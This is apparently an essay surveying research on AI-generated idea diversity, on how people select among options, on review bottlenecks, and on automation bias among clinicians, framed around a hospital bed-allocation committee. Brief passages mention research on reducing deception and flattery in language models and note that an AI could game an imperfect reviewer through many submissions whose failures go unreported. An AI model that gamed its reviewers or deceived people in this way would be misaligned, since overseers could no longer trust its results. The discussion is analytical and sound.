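Terwiesch and colleagues tried several ways to make AI-generated ideas less alike. The table gives diversity as 1 minus average similarity, so higher figures mean more varied ideas. All rows except the students and the mixed pool show results from the model GPT-4o.

| Source of 100 ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students alone | 0.773 |
| Mixed pool from four companies' models | 0.763 |
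| Random student personas | 0.757 |
| New solutions to problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| Random design constraints, such as "must fold flat" | 0.735 |
| Instructions to draft ideas, then make them more different | 0.698 |
| A random Shakespeare sonnet before the request | 0.686 |
| Plain request | 0.679 |
| Two rounds of making each idea bolder | 0.575 |
| A separate session for each idea | 0.452 |

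The mixed pool was statistically as diverse as the students' ideas. A single model could do almost as well, but this depended on which one was used. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.756 on its own, while o3-mini scored 0.495 because it kept proposing desk organisers.

Having people pick the problem and the model solve it fits the idea that people should frame the problem. But random personas worked at least as well, so this result doesn't show that the variety must come from a person. The variety does have to be relevant to the task, since the sonnets had little effect.

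Asking for bolder ideas failed because it made many of them converge on the same features, particularly scents. Separate sessions probably failed because the model had no access to its earlier answers and so couldn't avoid repeating them. A hospital might therefore get less variety by having twelve staff members consult the same chatbot separately than by having one person ask it for twelve different drafts.

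Stranger instructions didn't reliably make the ideas more varied either. Personas such as a Mars colonist or a sentient cloud moved the AI's ideas away from the students' ideas, but the new ideas also clustered together. Raising a model's "temperature", which makes its word choices more random, increased diversity from 0.618 to 0.679, but raising it further often produced nonsense.

Another option is to accept that GPT-4o's ideas are similar and generate more of them. The researchers measured the distance (1 minus similarity) from each of the 200 student ideas to the nearest GPT-4o idea. Going from 100 to 1,000 GPT-4o ideas cut the average distance by about an eighth, from 0.546 to 0.478, and the decline hadn't levelled off. The distance for the student idea that was hardest to match fell by less, from 0.762 to 0.711. Somebody would still have to read all the generated ideas.

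*IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 kinds of prompt on a wider range of problems, giving five models 81 briefs on subjects from irrigation systems to political campaigns. Short requests for wild or unconventional ideas often raised novelty more than elaborate versions of professional creativity methods. The models' solutions still resembled one another and leaned strongly towards digital technology. A better prompt can therefore improve individual ideas without making one company's model good at finding ideas that another company's model missed.

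### Have newer models become more varied?

Terwiesch and colleagues compared models released between March 2023 and February 2025. Most of the later models wrote more varied lists than the original GPT-4, though variety did not increase consistently with release date.

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) found that answers from different companies' models have become more alike. They studied 68 models released from March 2023 to July 2026, comparing models that came out at about the same time. On a task asking for unusual uses of objects, the average distance between answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. The fall was smaller on 100 open-ended requests from real users, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

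Both results can be true. One company's model may write a more varied list than it used to, while that list becomes more like its competitors' lists. If so, mixing models would bring less variety than it did in the product contest. But *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*, which used 25 measures of content and form on models from 2024 to 2026, found that each model's outputs had become more alike and that different models had not become more like one another. Its different measures and shorter period might explain part of this disagreement, which is unresolved.

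It is also hard to say how much similarity is too much. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 models 50 times for a metaphor about time. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver", and warned of a long-term threat to human creativity.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead found one dominant image and many rare ones. In 750 answers from 15 other models, 80% used the river and 14% the weaver. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Their more general objection is that Jiang and colleagues judged similarity against answers to unrelated questions, although two answers to the same question share a topic even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded the original similarity threshold.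 The models' answers exceeded it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the effect isn't real, and they point out that the original experiment had no human answers for comparison.

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers to standard creativity tests resembled one another more than people's answers did, even after allowing for differences in structure. In *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026), Moon, Johnson and colleagues compared people with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, on college admissions essays, unusual uses for a brick or knife, and advice about a personal problem. They scored each answer by how far it lay from the usual clusters of ideas and how poorly it fitted any one of them. People's answers scored about one standard deviation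 higher on all three tasks. On uses for a brick, people's answers also scored higher than a pool of answers from 66 models, so mixing models didn't remove the gap.

Moon and colleagues then asked whether the human ideas that AI seldom reached were good. More unusual answers went with better results on five of the nine outcomes they checked, which included creativity ratings and the essay writers' later grades, and showed no clear link with the other four. This seems to conflict with the product contest, where shoppers disliked the student ideas furthest from GPT-4's. Part of the explanation may be that unusual ideas score well on originality almost by definition. The ratings of how well the advice would work are a fairer test, and they showed no clear link in either direction. So ideas that AI misses may be worth having for some purposes but not for others. Moon and colleagues' paper has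 not yet been peer reviewed, and neither it nor Patel and colleagues' paper repeats the purchase-intent test with 2026 models.

### Adding to people's ideas or replacing them

Even a narrow list from the software widens the range of options if people add it to their own. If the bed committee has drafted six kinds of rule and the software supplies a seventh, the committee has gained an option. The range can shrink when the software's drafts replace drafts that people would have written, or influence what they write.

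AI might also widen the range of options each user considers while narrowing the range across all users. In a 2024 experiment that Patel and colleagues describe, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser gave some writers access to AI-generated ideas. Judges found those writers' stories more creative and better written, but the stories were more alike than those written without AI. Similarly, fifty hospitals using the same model might each consider more rules than before, but all consider the same ones. A country that learns by comparing its hospitals would then have fewer policies to compare.

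Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, tested how the division of work between people and AI affects the ideas they produce. They asked 486 people in Britain for new uses for car parts, such as cameras or steering wheels. In one group, each person wrote up to ten words and GPT-4.1 turned them into a full idea. In another, the model offered facts and analogies from other fields, then asked questions while the person developed the idea. Other groups got suggestions, a plain chatbot or no AI.

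Car industry experts rated the quality of the rewritten ideas at 3.11 on average and the question group's ideas at 2.96, compared with 2.68 for people without AI. But the rewritten ideas were the least diverse of any group's, with a diversity score of 0.309, compared with 0.343 for people without AI and 0.379 for the question group. In a sample of 20 conversations with the rewriting model, 90% of people accepted its version without developing it further. People in the question group felt the idea was more their own but found the task more demanding.

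A second experiment, in which 640 people invented products for students, supported most of these findings. Questions again led to more diverse ideas than a single rewrite, but not significantly more than when a model revised the idea in several steps. People with the plain chatbot produced more varied ideas than the question group, but of lower quality. The best arrangement therefore depends on the task. Still, the question format improved quality without the loss of variety that came with a single rewrite. It partly reverses the usual proposal, because the machine prompts and the person does much of the generating.

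Pairing people with a chatbot doesn't guarantee variety. Moon and colleagues found that people who worked with GPT-4 on uses for a fork came up with a narrower range of ideas than people who had worked without AI. It is safer for members of the bed committee to write their own drafts before they see the software's.

But human ideas aren't always a useful starting point. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI systems devise training methods to reduce faults in language models, such as deception or flattery. On deception, the best of these methods outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. Giving the systems human ideas to start from did not improve their results. Public tests can score such methods, so a system can try many and drop the failures without asking anybody. Making many attempts therefore helps such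 a system far more than it helps a committee that has no test for fairness and depends on how well its members choose.

### Variety that matters ethically

For an ethics committee, the most important kind of breadth is how many of the relevant moral considerations and affected people at least one option takes into account. None of these experiments measures this.

The personal problem that Moon and colleagues used comes closest. A student called Becky learns that her flatmate is stealing food from the pizzeria where they both work. He is a close friend, and he needs his wages to pay his share of the rent, which she depends on. Raters scored the originality and quality of the advice, and software measured how much it differed from the usual answers. Nobody counted how many answers considered the employer, or another employee who might get the blame. Carichon and colleagues included ethical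 dilemmas among their 81 briefs but scored the answers only with automatic measures of the text.

Embedding similarity is a poor measure of how much two options differ in substance. "Youngest patient first" and "oldest patient first" differ by one word and would probably count as close, although they favour opposite groups. Two descriptions of the same lottery, one in legal language and one in plain English, might count as further apart.

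A more direct test is possible. Before anyone sees a draft, nurses, lawyers, patients' groups and disability organisations could list the considerations and people that a bed rule ought to take into account. Researchers could then calculate

coverage = considerations that at least one draft addresses / all considerations on the list

Suppose the list has 20 considerations, of which the committee's own drafts address 12, the software's drafts address 11, and the two sets together address 15. Adding the software's drafts to the committee's would raise coverage from 60% to 75%, even though the software's set is the narrower one. Using the software's drafts instead of the committee's would lower coverage to 55%. If the software's moral outlook were narrow, extra drafts from it might add nothing. The list itself would also have gaps, and neither set's coverage would fall for missing a consideration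 that nobody thought to write down.

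## Can people choose well from what a machine proposes?

Even if the software's drafts cover considerations that the bed committee had missed, patients benefit only if the committee recognises the draft that handles those considerations well. The value of a wide range of options is therefore limited by how well people can choose among them.

### What a long list is worth to an imperfect judge

For independent options and an imperfect judge, the earlier formula for the best option becomes

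expected quality of the chosen option = mean + r × s × m(n)

As before, s is the spread of quality and r is the judge's accuracy, measured as a correlation. The value of m(n) is 1.54 for 10 options, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

Multiplying by r is necessary because the highest score in a list usually reflects both merit and luck. The top score among 100 drafts is about 2.51 standard deviations above the average. If r is 0.3, that draft's quality is on average only 0.3 × 2.51, or 0.75, standard deviations above the average, and the rest of its lead is scoring error.

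A careful committee with an r of 0.6 and ten drafts gains 0.92 s over a draft taken at random. A hasty committee with an r of 0.3 gains 0.46 s from the same ten drafts, 0.75 s from a hundred and 0.97 s from 1,000. It would need nearly 600 drafts to match the careful committee's gain from ten. The hasty committee should expect a better winner from a longer list, but also one that falls further short of its score. The shortfall is about 1.1 standard deviations with ten drafts and about 2.3 with 1,000.

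r depends on how long people spend reading. Suppose an hour per draft gives an r of 0.6 and six minutes gives 0.3. In ten hours the committee could read ten drafts carefully and gain 0.92 s, or skim a hundred and gain 0.75 s. In twenty hours it could read twenty carefully and gain 1.12 s, or skim a hundred, carefully reread the ten that seemed best, and gain about 1.4 s if the errors in the two readings are unrelated. Long lists can therefore help people who organise their reading well, provided r is well above zero.

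### Evidence on how people choose

Brainstorming is meant to help groups end up with better ideas by producing more of them. Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe note in *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection* that, in earlier research, groups that produced more ideas also produced more good ones, but the ideas they selected were no better.

In 2010 the same three psychologists reported that people choosing among their own ideas favoured feasible and desirable ones at the expense of originality. When told to pick creative ideas, people did so more often but liked their choices less. A hospital may be right to prefer a workable rule to an original one, but people choosing this way can discard much of the extra novelty in a list unless somebody asks for it. The psychologists' 2009 paper, *After the brainstorm*, concludes that the right selection criteria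 are essential.

Thinking harder doesn't always help people choose better ideas. *People suck at recognizing creative ideas* (University of Groningen, 2020) describes two experiments in which some people chose by intuition and others by deliberation. The intuitive group picked ideas that were more creative than the average idea in the pool, while the deliberate group did not. The intuitive choices were more original but no more useful. Intuition is also hard to defend when a committee has to explain its rule to a patient's family.

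Software could also help people choose. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested this with MIT Solve, a programme that looks for new solutions to social problems. They recruited 72 experts and 156 community screeners. Some screened without AI, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and written reasons for it. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 innovations, according to Lane and Boussioux (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*.

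Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) report in the conference version that screeners with AI help rejected more innovations, especially on subjective criteria, and that the AI's reasons swayed experts as well as novices. Lane and Boussioux found that the written reasons made people rely more on the AI without strengthening their own judgement. The harsher screening might still have been better, because nobody knows the right answers at such an early stage. But if people rely on the machine's reasons, their r moves towards the machine's. A committee that asks its drafting software to explain which draft is best may add little to the software's choice.

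### Ideas that looked better than they were

Measuring r properly requires carrying out the ideas, including those that a selector would have rejected. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this for research on language models in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. They started with written proposals that experts had already rated, some from human experts and others from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. They randomly assigned 43 of the ideas, 24 from the AI and 19 from people, to 43 other researchers, who each spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

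| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas as proposals | AI ideas carried out | Human ideas as proposals | Human ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI's ideas were rated higher than the human ideas on all four measures before they were carried out, and lower on all four afterwards. With only 43 ideas, the final human lead could be due to chance, but the larger drop in the AI ideas' ratings is much harder to attribute to chance. Someone using the early ratings to choose from a mixed list would have favoured the AI's ideas without getting better results.

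The gap arose partly because the first reviewers often assumed a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether it worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and high running costs. Some AI proposals had also earned credit for promising things nobody could afford to do, such as recruiting native speakers of many languages to judge the results. Six AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation for this reason, but the gap remained when the researchers excluded them.

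The ratings were also a poor guide to which ideas were better within each set. The correlation between overall scores before and after was −0.09 for the AI's ideas and 0.16 for people's, and across all four measures it ranged from −0.32 to 0.21. These are direct but rough estimates of r. With 24 AI ideas, a true value of about 0.3 would still fit the data, and disagreement among the final reviewers pulls the estimates towards zero. Even so, the careful committee's 0.6 looks optimistic for research proposals of this kind. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, and results may differ in other fields or with newer models.

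People can judge finished work more reliably, but producing it takes more time and money. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, and they did all the engineering without help. The original authors then graded the agents' papers and clearly rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. These reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, although Kirgis and colleagues consider the poor quality unambiguous. A second system made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

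Grading at this depth takes experts days, which is why there were only two papers. Ordinary conference reviewing is quicker but much less consistent. Kirgis and colleagues report that NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. About half of the variation in scores was subjective. If the other half reflected quality perfectly, r would be √0.5, or about 0.71, but it is probably lower.

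A machine can also benefit from a judge's mistakes by making many attempts. If a committee wrongly accepts one poor paper in ten, a system that submits twenty poor papers has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. Kirgis and colleagues warn that a developer could then report the acceptance without mentioning the failures.

Their agents did get useful criticism from AI reviewers. The AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and they raised many of the problems that the human reviewers found later. They therefore look promising for initial screening. However, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty compared with expert reviews. The ideas that such a reviewer kept might be sound but not very original.

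### Options that should never pass

As well as choosing the best draft, the committee must reject any that are ethically unacceptable, however many lives they would save. Suppose 10% of drafts are unacceptable, and the reviewer accepts 20% of those along with every acceptable draft. Out of 1,000 drafts, the reviewer accepts 900 acceptable and 20 unacceptable ones, so 2.2% of the accepted drafts are unacceptable. If the reviewer misses 60% of the unacceptable drafts instead, that share rises to 60 out of 960, or 6.3%.

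Real reviewers also reject sound options. If this one rejected 30% of the acceptable drafts and still missed 20% of the bad ones, 3.1% of the accepted drafts would be bad, because fewer good drafts would be accepted.

The more serious problem is that the committee chooses a high-scoring draft from those the reviewer accepts, and a draft may score well because of what is wrong with it. Draft A, for instance, got its extra survivors partly by making disabled patients wait. Suppose forecast survival averages one standard deviation higher for unacceptable drafts than for acceptable ones, with the same spread. Among accepted drafts that score at least two standard deviations above the average acceptable one, about 13% are unacceptable if the reviewer misses 20% of unacceptable drafts, and about 32% are if the reviewer misses 60%. A committee that selects more strongly for a measured benefit therefore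 needs a more reliable ethical review.

### When proposals outrun the reviewers

The share that reviewers miss is likely to rise when they have more to read. At software companies, AI can give reviewers more to read by making changes quicker to write. A programmer normally submits a change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before the change joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer.

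The company roughly reached the target after ten months. The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People didn't review less in total. On these figures, the number of changes with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment and still commented on about three a month.

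Quality did not visibly suffer, as the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. This suggests either that much of the lost reviewing had been unnecessary or that the automated reviewers made up for it. He and colleagues caution that such measures miss many defects and any slow decline in how easy the code is to maintain. The results also come from a single company with generous AI budgets.

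Public code shows a similar pattern, but the pressure on reviewers seems to come mainly from a few very productive users. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of the changes that did. That gap vanished once the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. But for people running fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. A hospital might have the same problem if one person could submit 200 draft policies in an afternoon.

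### When a program can check the answer

In mathematics, having computers check proofs is a better remedy than hiring more reviewers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of results by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Mathematicians would need a very long time to referee all the manuscripts, but OpenAI had also translated many of the proofs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have such a proof.

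OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and the company revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but worries about errors in the more than half that have no Lean proof.

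When Lean checks a proof, it confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions and definitions somebody typed in. If two of the assumptions contradict each other, it will accept a proof of anything. The blogger Zvi wrote of an earlier batch of results, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, that having Lean proofs doesn't guarantee that all the results prove what they claim to. A person still has to compare the formal statement with the claim, which is usually much quicker than checking the whole argument.

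Lean can't check whether a result is new, either. One of the earlier results was less novel than it first appeared, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, as Scientific American reported. Lean also can't make a paper readable. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. The independent group advising OpenAI said that publication was the start of a process and that people need time to understand the work, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

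AI can also look for errors in mathematics that nobody has translated into Lean. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger sorted papers that had not yet been peer reviewed according to whether a search had found counterexamples to their claims. Serious errors, which required reworking a central claim, appeared in about 6% of 656 papers from before August 2026 and 1.5% of 137 papers from August and September. Many of his colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, which may explain the fall, although the two groups of papers could differ in other ways.

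### Why ethical checks are rarely cheap

Checking takes little effort when people can state beforehand what would count as a mistake and a program can look for it. Some ethical requirements can be checked this way. Software could search every draft bed rule for any mention of skin colour. It could also apply each draft to last winter's patients and count how many people with disabilities would have lost a bed. Testing a thousand drafts would take about as much work as testing ten, and the committee should run these tests.

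Such tests leave a gap, as a Lean proof does, between the statement a program checks and the claim people care about. A draft might never mention disability but give priority to patients likely to leave intensive care quickly, which could put many disabled patients last. The count would reveal this, but somebody has to decide how large a difference is unfair and whether a medical reason excuses it. In mathematics, people usually agree on what a theorem should say before they argue about its proof. The committee's members may disagree about fairness itself, and although they hoped the test would settle that dispute, they have to return to it to write the test.

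Ethical mistakes are also harder to notice afterwards. A faulty program may crash, and an expert who is shown a sign error can recognise it within minutes. But an unfair rule can stay in use for years without anyone noticing a problem, and the patients turned away under it may never learn which rule was responsible. To find the harm in advance, the committee needs readers who know the lives of the people affected, such as a dialysis nurse or a disability organisation. If five such readers each need four hours per draft, reviewing a hundred drafts takes 2,000 hours.

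The committee is adopting only one rule, so it doesn't need to find every unacceptable draft. It can run the quick tests on all of them, rank those that pass, and give only the top draft the full 20-hour reading. If that draft fails, the readers move on to the next. Even if 32% of the leading drafts were unacceptable, they would read only about one and a half on average to find one that passed, assuming they catch what the quick tests missed. A software company that merges thousands of changes can't do this, because every change it accepts goes into use.

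## Do human reviewers catch machine errors?

The bed committee planned to have people who know the affected patients spend 20 hours reading its leading draft. This protects patients only if the readers notice what is wrong with the draft. Once a rule is in force, the consultant who signs each allocation and the duty doctor who can stop one must also notice errors to protect patients. All of them are checking software that is usually right, and people tend to be bad at this.

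### Why people miss errors

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a research review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, traces much of the failure to catch machine errors to attention. People with several tasks look least at the one that seems to be running fine on its own, so a doctor with a full ward watches the patients rather than the allocation screen. Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that neither practice nor instructions prevent it.

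Some of this neglect is sensible. Suppose a doctor takes five minutes to check an allocation and catches nine errors in ten. If the software gets one allocation in ten wrong, the doctor finds an error about once every 56 minutes of checking. If it gets one in a hundred wrong, each error takes more than nine hours to find. A doctor who spends those hours with patients isn't necessarily careless, but nobody will then be checking for serious errors.

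People can also look at the relevant information and still miss the error. In experiments where an aid gave wrong directions, some participants skipped part of the information that would have exposed the mistake. Others saw the reading that contradicted the aid but gave it too little weight, or looked at it without taking it in. A hospital that logs which screens its doctors open could detect skipped information, but not the other two failures.

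A person who sees the machine's answer first can also anchor on it and adjust too little. A language model's fluent prose may add to the effect. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite research in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style as a sign of accuracy. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats the idea that fluency worsens automation bias as plausible but not directly tested in the studies it covers.

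### Cockpits and scans

The classic measurement comes from simulated flights that Skitka ran in the late 1990s with eighty students, half of whom had a monitoring aid. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while those without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. The aid also gave six directives that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that the instruments were always right.

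The students did what the aid told them even though they underrated it, guessing that it was about 82% reliable when it was about 94%. Too much trust in the aid therefore doesn't explain why they followed it when it was wrong. Overall, they responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events with the aid, against 84 without it. The aid prevented many ordinary slips but left people much worse at handling the few events where it failed.

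Trained specialists make mistakes similar to those of students playing an unfamiliar game. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast-imaging findings. Each image came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

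| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. They resisted wrong AI suggestions better than their colleagues, but still got more than half of those cases wrong.

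The drop from 80% to 20% may overstate the harm done by bad advice. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so part of the 80% may be due to good advice, and we don't know what the radiologists would have scored alone. There was also no real AI. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the experiment measured how people respond to supposed algorithmic advice, not how they use a working product. Real products may be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, which would leave fewer errors to catch but might also make radiologists less wary.

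*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) did include readings without AI. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature of a blood vessel as an aneurysm (a dangerous bulge). Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings on their own, but in only 7 of 30 after seeing the false alarm. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience seems to have protected readers completely here but only partly with the mammograms, though each experiment had only a few very experienced readers.

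The results for pathologists seem much milder. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour and whether the figure was above 25%. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched from their initial answer on the 25% threshold to the AI's answer 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The researchers report those 38 cases as an automation bias rate of about 7% of all assessments.

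But 38 out of 560 is not directly comparable with the mammogram figures, because the 560 include every assessment in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert. Experts could give up a right answer for a wrong suggestion only when the AI was wrong, so the rate among those cases must have been higher. Time pressure didn't change how often experts gave up a right answer, but when they did, their estimates appeared to be further from the truth under time pressure.

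### Doctors with a language model

AI's mistakes can still mislead doctors who have been trained to use it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

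Physicians who received flawed AI recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received error-free ones scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half of the cases in the first group had flawed recommendations, so the loss on those cases would be about 28 points if the other half were unaffected. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. It also had no untrained group, so the training course may have reduced the harm from the errors without eliminating it.

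Showing doctors the evidence behind an AI's answer might help them catch its errors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, and after each one saw the answer chosen by an AI assistant called CORA, with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

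The physicians became more accurate overall. The table covers the cases where advice could change whether the final answer was right.

| | Physician found at least one passage supportive | Physician found none supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

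Looking for a supportive passage was a reasonable way to decide. When most of the physicians who rated a question found one, CORA was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. This approach failed when a passage dealt with the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer. In 15 decisions, physicians dropped a correct answer after reading the sources, perhaps because of what they had read.

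The 35% comes from only 23 decisions, and its margin of error runs from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also didn't randomly assign convincing sources to answers. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to accept it may have rated the passages more generously. The researchers propose an experiment that would separate these explanations by attaching good, irrelevant or no sources to both right and wrong answers.

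Results from a working clinic are more reassuring, but they address a narrower question. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), researchers checked whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. They couldn't reliably distinguish notes by doctors who had its help from notes by those who didn't. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but copying would be hard to detect if the chatbot mostly wrote what the doctors would have written anyway. The researchers also didn't plant errors to test whether doctors would notice them.

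### What remedies achieve and what they cost

Making people more sceptical also costs some good advice, so a remedy has to save more right answers than it loses. Let W be the number of cases where the person is right and the advice is wrong, and R the number where the person is wrong and the advice is right. If a remedy raises the rate of rejecting wrong advice by a, and the rate of rejecting right advice by b, it increases the number of correct answers when

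W × a > R × b

In the dermatology experiment, W was 48 and R was 171. A remedy that made physicians reject 20 percentage points more of the wrong advice would save about ten answers, but it would lose as many if it also made them reject 5.6 points more of the right advice. The better the machine, the more precisely a remedy has to pick out its errors, unless giving up a right answer does more harm than keeping a wrong one.

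The best-known remedy for over-reliance is to ask people to decide before they see the machine's advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists this among the "cognitive forcing" measures, which make people think. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three such measures on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some participants decided first, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only on request. Taken together, the measures reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which is a problem for companies that sell software to its users.

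The gain may come partly from people stubbornly defending an answer they have already written down. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The dermatology physicians also all decided first, and they still rejected correct advice in 61 of 171 cases and accepted wrong advice in 17 of 48.

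Deciding before seeing the AI's answer also uses up the time the AI was supposed to save, because the person has to do the whole job first. A forced pause takes less time per case, but thirty seconds on each of 10,000 allocations adds up to 83 hours, and a doctor may spend the pause thinking about something else.

Explanations help in some tasks and do harm in others, which seems to depend on whether they make checking easier. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people solve mazes with an AI's help. In hard mazes, a highlighted route let people quickly see whether the AI's answer worked, and over-reliance fell. People have little reason to check an explanation when doing so takes as much effort as solving the original problem.

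Many medical explanations are of that second sort. In an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023), 457 American clinicians diagnosed patients who had acute breathing failure. Advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with working alone. When the AI also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower, and the small improvement could be due to chance. Doctors can see from the highlighting which areas the AI used, but they still have to work out what those areas mean. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites this result and another in which explanations that contained errors made physicians agree more with the diagnoses presented.

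The bed committee could use the same test when choosing its software. If the software points out that a draft breaks the committee's fourth criterion and shows the two passages side by side, members can confirm the problem in a minute. Three paragraphs on why the draft is fair would take much longer to assess and might persuade the members without helping them check anything.

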